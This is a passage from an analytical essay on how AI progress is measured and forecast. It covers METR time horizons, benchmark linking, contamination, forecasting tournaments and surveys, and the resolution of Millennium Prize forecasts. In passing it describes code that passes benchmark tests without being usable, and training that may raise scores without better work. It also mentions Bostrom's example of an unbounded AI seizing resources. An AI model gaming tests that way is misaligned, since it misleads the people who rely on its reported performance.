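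Longer tasks make the suite useful again, but Cotra doubts that very long horizons mean much. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. They can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide projects that take years of work. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of 8,000 hours would differ little from one of 80. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project that way might itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

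### Growth rates and levels

The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in these times and recalculated everything. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

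- Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up on a task would probably have needed longer than the people who finished, so leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

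Measured growth rates are more reliable than measured levels because many errors affect all models alike. If every estimate of how long a task takes people is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, but the growth rate stays the same. A forecast that the horizon will double three times in a year is therefore easier to test than a forecast that AI will do tasks that truly take people 40 hours. An error in the level by a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress at recent rates.

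An error in the human task times that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the short tasks would have. METR would then have underestimated the length of the long tasks, and true horizons would have grown faster than its trend shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

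The growth rate also depends on how the time horizon is defined. Because people fail long tasks too, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is probably less stable, because it depends on where two downward-sloping curves cross, one for the AI's reliability and one for people's. When the slopes are similar, a small shift in either curve moves the crossing point a long way.

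Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with comparing growth rates. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty rose steadily with the time humans need over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, which predicted results on withheld tasks better. However, METR's published horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability once both are on the same scale, so METR's chart seems to describe past growth in ability well. But there may be another flat stretch, or a steep one, above 30 hours. The horizon could then leap or stall while ability grew at its usual rate.

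### Results for other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly technical and have answers that a program can mark. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares horizons across kinds of software engineering (SWE) task. It estimates that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite; the author had expected four times. The author thought their horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If these estimates are right, the same models' horizons were 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the internal ones.

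He attributes the difference to how the models work. When a task is easy to check, a model can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so most mistakes do little harm. In two large software projects, his system completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of human work. On an AI research task where others had already found the easy improvements, it completed the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of human work. It was bad at coming up with ideas and choosing which to pursue. These are one person's estimates from a few projects, but errors in METR's human times are far too small to explain the gap.

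In METR's November 2026 update, models did badly on the tasks that required judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, and Newsroom America reports that they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

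A test on which no model produces anything useful has the same defect as a saturated one. It can't distinguish a model that is close to designing a useful evaluation from one that is far from it, so nobody can extrapolate from it. Showing a trend would require finer grades or easier tasks of the same kind.

Epoch AI's measurements are also biased towards checkable work. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to rule out a change.

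*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from capability index values with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A Redwood estimate had put the gap for internal tasks at a factor of two or three, but that was for earlier models, at 50% reliability, and relative to METR's suite. Some of Naam's larger gap may come from the conversion between the index and the horizon, or from the weakness of 80% horizons as a measure. His comparison is still evidence against reading an extrapolated horizon as the length of job that AI can do in a real company.

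### How a capability index links benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI, like the time horizon, uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, the log-odds of a model's score, ln(score / (1 − score)), equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test, a middle model scores 95% on the easy test and 30% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 70% on the hard test. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the old model's ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the middle model's is 2.94. The middle model's 30% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty 0.85 above the model's ability, at 3.79. The newest model's 70% puts its ability another 0.85 higher, at 4.64. The method thus places the old and newest models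 3.25 units apart, though they never took the same test.

The distance depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 98% on the easy test instead of 95%, its ability would be 3.89, and the newest model's ability would rise by 0.95 without a retest. Three percentage points on an almost saturated test would have widened the measured gap by 29%. A few wrong answer keys could cause this, and so could a model having seen the answers in training. An index built from many models and benchmarks is much more robust than this chain of three, but it has the same weakness if the only models linking two generations of tests score near the top of the old tests and near the bottom of the new ones.

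Costa tested a real link, the one between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models that had taken both. If the new test were harder by a constant amount, a line relating scores on one to scores on the other would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, so the tests seemed to fit together well, but it was 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with the logarithm of the percentages. Whether progress looks continuous across the two tests therefore depends on the scale the analyst chooses. Even on the best scale, six models are only enough to reliably detect a slope that is wrong by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% error would take 23 models for this link and 31 for the link between METR's two versions.

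Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A rise from 140 to 150 on an index might be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 150 to 160. Claims that progress has accelerated, including METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, depend on the units being at least roughly equal. Forecasts of an index's value or of which model will rank first don't depend on equal units.

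A high index value also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Contamination and code that only passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, shows how a score can rise for reasons other than ability. Its 500 problems are real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and people checked that each was clear and solvable. The model gets the code as it was before the fix and has to fix the bug, and the project's tests then check its changes. However, the original fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in its training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can pass by remembering the fix, and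 its score then overstates how well it would do on a new bug.

The problem affects several benchmarks. Costa's record of events includes contamination findings, corrections and replacements across SWE-bench, MMLU, METR's suite and others. Contamination is a particular problem for forecasting questions because they usually resolve according to the published score. A forecaster who predicted a score of 80% because she expected models to get better at programming gets full credit even if leaked answers accounted for the last ten points. Problems written after a model's training data was collected avoid this, but their scores can't be compared with older ones unless enough models take both sets.

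Passing the tests is also a weaker standard than writing code that people would use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief online summary, maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce acceptable fixes for about 40% of the problems. If the rejected share stayed constant, scores would still track the growth in useful work. But training against automatic tests could raise scores without improving the code, and the benchmark alone wouldn't show this.

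### How little independent data there is

Costa first tried to build a forecast of AI milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support one. His audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Many forecasts relate capability to training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, so they need measurements of both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is a measure of capability.

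All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and none of those eight was a 2026 release. Statistical methods for filling in missing values usually assume that the gaps are unrelated to the quantity in question. That is implausible here because companies have become more secretive about compute as their models have become more capable. Forecasts that extrapolate horizons over calendar time don't need compute figures, so the missing compute estimates don't affect them directly. But they can't be used to predict what would happen if spending on compute slowed.

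The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa squares each source's share and adds the squares to get 0.542, the same concentration as 1.85 sources of equal size. All 52 METR results share a set of tasks, human times and a fitting method, so an error in any of these can affect all of them. Correctly predicting ten METR horizons is therefore much closer to passing one test than ten. These figures describe only Costa's sample, not all published evaluations, and he chose the sample partly for an analysis that needed METR's data.

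### Forecasts these measurements can settle

The clearest tests come from predictions of large changes within the range that the tasks cover well. In early 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, shorter by a factor of 3.5. That gap is larger than any plausible measurement error, so anyone who had confidently predicted the jump was wrong.

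Anyone who concluded from this that progress was about to stall was proved wrong just as clearly six months later, when the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was more than twice GPT-5's horizon. But the same interval did not help decide between forecasts of 10 and 40 hours.

Disputes about the shape of growth are harder to settle. Moss fitted four growth curves to the data from version 1.1 and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. More data will eventually distinguish between them, provided that METR can keep adding tasks that are long enough to measure the horizons at which the curves diverge.

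Forecasts of automated AI research depend on things that METR's time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure. After seeing how well models did on large, easily checked tasks, Redwood's author raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30%. He also thinks that such tasks currently make up little of that research, because most of it involves expensive experiments or requires judgement. Whether so large an increase was justified depends on how far skill at checkable work can substitute for judgement or help to produce it. A longer time horizon would be consistent with either answer.

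## Forecasting tournaments and yearly surveys

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, asked the same people about events of the next few years and about catastrophes up to 2100. The tournament is the most direct test so far of whether good short-term forecasters hold particular views about distant risks.

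### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, so it closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts typically worked on one of the risks the tournament covered, such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

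*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants can win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Such prizes can't work for questions about 2100, so participants also had an incentive to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

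By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. These include MATH, a set of competition problems, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

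| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. However, all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so together they provide little more evidence than a single observation, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

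The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

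That may be part of why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, but few questions were about them.

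The no-change rule also gives human extinction a probability of zero in every year until 2100, and its good record on the tournament's questions is no reason to believe that forecast.

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. Similarly, Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its platform and found that its crowd forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It also rejected a claim that its record on yes/no questions was close to chance.

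### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's main purpose was to compare short-run accuracy with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations between them were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe than the least accurate quarter.

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the result makes a strong link between participants' scores and their views of the risk unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the link between skill and those views, because a score from 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens correlations. If the same people answered another 38 similar questions, their two scores might have a correlation of, say, 0.25. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would then appear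 in the data as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and the tournament would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. A true correlation of 0.6 would almost certainly have been detected.

Combining questions on different topics may also have hidden a real pattern. Participants who expected dramatic change of every kind did better on the AI benchmark questions and worse on questions about disasters that did not happen. If these participants were also the most worried about AI, the two effects would partly cancel, leaving them with average scores. Scoring each topic separately would be more informative, but each score would rest on even fewer questions.

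The null result counts against explaining the disagreement as bad forecasting by either the worried or the unworried participants, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging existential risk. Even a clear correlation would have left the main question open, because the same benchmark scores in 2024 are compatible with very different views about 2100.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour. Other questions are closer than any benchmark to the effects people care about. They concern labour force participation in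 rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services.

With the 2030 results, the same people will have scores for forecasts made two to three years ahead and up to eight years ahead. These scores will test whether accuracy over the shorter period predicts accuracy over the longer one. If it doesn't, there will be little reason to expect it to predict accuracy over 78 years. If it does, that will be encouraging, but the jump from eight years to 78 will remain untested. All the forecasts were also made within the same few months of 2022, so an unusually fast decade for AI would shift many of the answers in the same direction.

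### One-year surveys

In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the first of a series of yearly forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, which ran until 2023. Forecasters in the first contest expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%. They were closer on MMLU, where they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%.

A later survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest, most respondents came through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance fast. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as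 human extinction.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
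| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially compared with those from 2021 and 2022. Four of the five outcomes were within 13 percentage points, or the equivalent, of the forecast. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's analyst read the respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely reasons for this error. Some people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

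Some of the accuracy was luck. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median from after it was about 10% too high, so the errors nearly cancelled in the overall median of 40%. The analyst had written in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he thinks he read too much into o3.

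The outcomes were also less reliable than they appear in the table. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI published its analysis, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast error from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period. The 25% FrontierMath score that respondents saw came from OpenAI's tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, which had given o3 only about 19%. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

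Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, so the respondents had a reasonable idea of how uncertain the scores were. Only 58% of the intervals for revenue contained the result.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion in the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion, which was about 4.8 times the 2024 total. The respondents had high expectations of AI, yet they underestimated how much people would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

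The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median probabilities were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many respondents had doubted that models would soon give a novice real help in making weapons of these kinds. All three rises happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

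These were the survey's closest questions to dangerous capabilities, and the answers depended on a company's decisions about its own products as well as on what the models could do. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, respondents were good at extending trends, which helps predict next year's scores but not an event that has no trend.

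The most important result for judging distant forecasts is that people with short and long timelines scored similarly on the benchmark questions. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected them later had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

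The two groups scored alike even though the people with short timelines tended to forecast somewhat higher benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. As an example, it contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mostly about how much benchmark scores indicate about progress toward human-level AI, and a survey of next year's scores can't settle that.

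### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured by then was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

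These numbers imply a doubling time. Growing from five hours to 24 in a year requires doubling every 5.3 months. Her 20th percentile corresponds to a doubling time of 7.6 months and her 80th to four months. Her range therefore ran from slightly slower than METR's original seven-month trend to the four-month pace METR reported later in January.

METR's February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, but on 5 March she concluded that her forecast had been much too low. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of rapid progress, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

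By November, according to Faisal's account of METR's update, recent models had reached about 40 hours, a working week. That is well above Cotra's January median but at her 80th percentile, and her corrected guess looks too high so far. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime and Cotra's guess concerned tasks like the old ones. Still, the forecasters who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 also overshot. A forecaster who learns that she has been underestimating AI can't work out from one surprising model how far to adjust.

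The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and repeats its surveys roughly monthly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Most of the questions concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, but a few short-term ones have already produced results.

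In late 2025 LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently within a few weeks.

However, a reader commented under that article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. With five successes out of 15, the usual 95% interval for a model's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%. The question also resolves on the best score that any model achieves on any version of the set, and when many models take a short test, the best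 score usually includes some luck.

The forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is a better test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was 18 minutes below the experts' median, with nearly eight months of the year left.

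The medians for experts and superforecasters imply that the horizon would double about every seven months, as in METR's original estimate. At the newer four-month pace, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel seems to have either relied on the older trend or expected a slowdown.

The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds for 2028. If the models with a 50% horizon of a working week had an 80% horizon a fifth as long, they had already reached eight hours in November 2026. The conversion is rough, and Moss argues that 80% horizons are a weak measure. But the estimate would have to be far off for the experts' date to look right.

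In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they no longer do on every question. When LEAP asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

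Within the AI Digest survey, where everyone answered the same questions, people with short timelines forecast no better than the others. The AI Digest respondents as a group predicted 2025 well, while LEAP's experts, whose median for AGI is 20 years later, have underestimated 2026. That comparison does not show that people with short timelines forecast better, because the two groups answered different questions about different years.

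LEAP's answers are also easy to misread. The survey asked experts to forecast what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and the average expert's forecast was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of a world with "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had not given a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" also thinks that most of the panel won't. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording.

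### An early arrival: the Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP (2025) reports a survey that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was when AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the other six.

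The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters for the end of 2030. The experts' median for the end of 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them were below 30% and another quarter were above 81%.

The first solution came a year later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous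 open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

The LEAP question still hasn't resolved. It resolves "yes" if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and "no" otherwise. Clay's own rules require publication in a suitable journal, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also defended its "unhurried" evaluation and said that rigorous human understanding of the proof was still to come.

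Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, saw in 2025 how much these rules mattered. He gave a 2% probability for the end of 2027, because meeting that deadline required a published solution by the end of 2025. He will probably get an excellent score on that question, although AI solved two of the problems before the deadline. A forecaster who answered 50% because she expected AI to find a proof in 2026 would get a bad score.

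The 2030 question could also give better scores to forecasters with less accurate views of AI. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, Clay could accept it in 2029. But with the Poincaré conjecture, Clay took seven years after publication to announce that the solution met the conditions. If that happens again, the 2030 question will resolve "no". Mayland, who gave it 40%, will then have a Brier score of 0.16, and the median expert will have a better score of 0.04, even though Mayland had the more accurate view of AI.

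LEAP also requires a majority of five specialists to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". This condition could be hard to meet for the Riemann Hypothesis, because hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the draft, which mathematicians are still checking, is correct, the specialists may doubt that the result needed AI, although they might still judge that Alpöge's approach did. The Navier–Stokes solution could settle the LEAP question on its own.

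Wording the question differently would give a different answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of these problems and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this before 2030, with a median of December 2035. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis probably wouldn't count, since Alpöge says he supplied the initial strategy and worked with Claude for about six weeks.

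Because of these rules, two experts could both forecast 20% for 2030 while disagreeing about how likely a proof was. One may have given a 20% chance to a proof by the end of 2028 and assumed that Clay would accept it in time. Another may have given a 50% chance to a proof by then and a 40% chance to Clay acting on it by 2030. If the chance of a proof was constant over time, the first expert gave about 6.5% to a proof within a year of the survey and the second about 19%. The event was therefore a serious surprise for the first expert and a mild one for the second, but we can't tell them apart from their answers to LEAP.

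The 2040 forecasts allow a rough comparison of optimists and pessimists about AI mathematics. Assuming a constant rate, an expert who gave 81% by 2040 gave about a 10% chance to a solution in the first year, and one who gave 30% gave about 2%. The likelihood ratio is about 4.5 in the optimist's favor, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give the optimist's view a probability of about 82%. That is a substantial change from one event, but it leaves the pessimist's view at about 18%, and even the optimist had thought a solution this early unlikely. Most people probably expected the chance to rise over time, in which case the early solution was more surprising for everyone.

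Murphy and colleagues put the 60% forecast for 2040 in their abstract in November 2025, so nobody picked this question out of hundreds after the fact. The most important reason for Mayland's higher forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The timing was nearly right, though OpenAI was the company that announced a solution. Mayland was surprised that other panellists hadn't given the statement more weight, but accepted that Clay's rules might explain their lower numbers. Executives of AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, and one good prediction doesn't make their other predictions reliable.

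The second solution surprised people who already knew about the first. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. When one was solved in November, anyone who had given it 50% gained a likelihood ratio of 5 over them. Specialists did no better. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. But the two surprises aren't independent, since both reflect how good AI had become at mathematics in 2026.

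All of this is evidence about forecasts of AI mathematics and, to a lesser degree, of other work that a computer can check. It supports the view that experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate progress there, as they did with the Mathematical Olympiad. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same people underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. Many panellists who gave low probabilities may have been thinking about how hard it is to invent new mathematics or how slowly Clay works, and neither has much to do with whether AI systems will be dangerous.

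Some people think the connection is closer. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Williams considers Yudkowsky's reading possible, but also thinks the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

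The proof would be evidence of danger only if it were more probable in a world where AI is close to catastrophic capabilities than in one where AI is merely excellent at mathematics. Someone who gave the first world a 5% chance should raise that to about 14% if they thought the proof three times as probable there, and leave it at 5% if they thought the proof equally probable in both. Bostrom used his example to warn about giving a powerful system a goal without limits, and he didn't include either probability.

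## Scenarios graded against events

A forecasting question concerns one event, but a scenario describes a series of them, so readers can also estimate how fast the real world is moving through the series. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the draft and started again. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that readers could check.

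To score such a story, someone has to decide which sentences count as predictions, what measurement settles each one, and when it falls due, because the story leaves these open. For example, AI 2027's authors gave two benchmark scores for "mid-2025". In a comment under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a check from July of that year, one of them explained that this meant the end of August and admitted that they had never made it clear.

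### How the authors measured the pace

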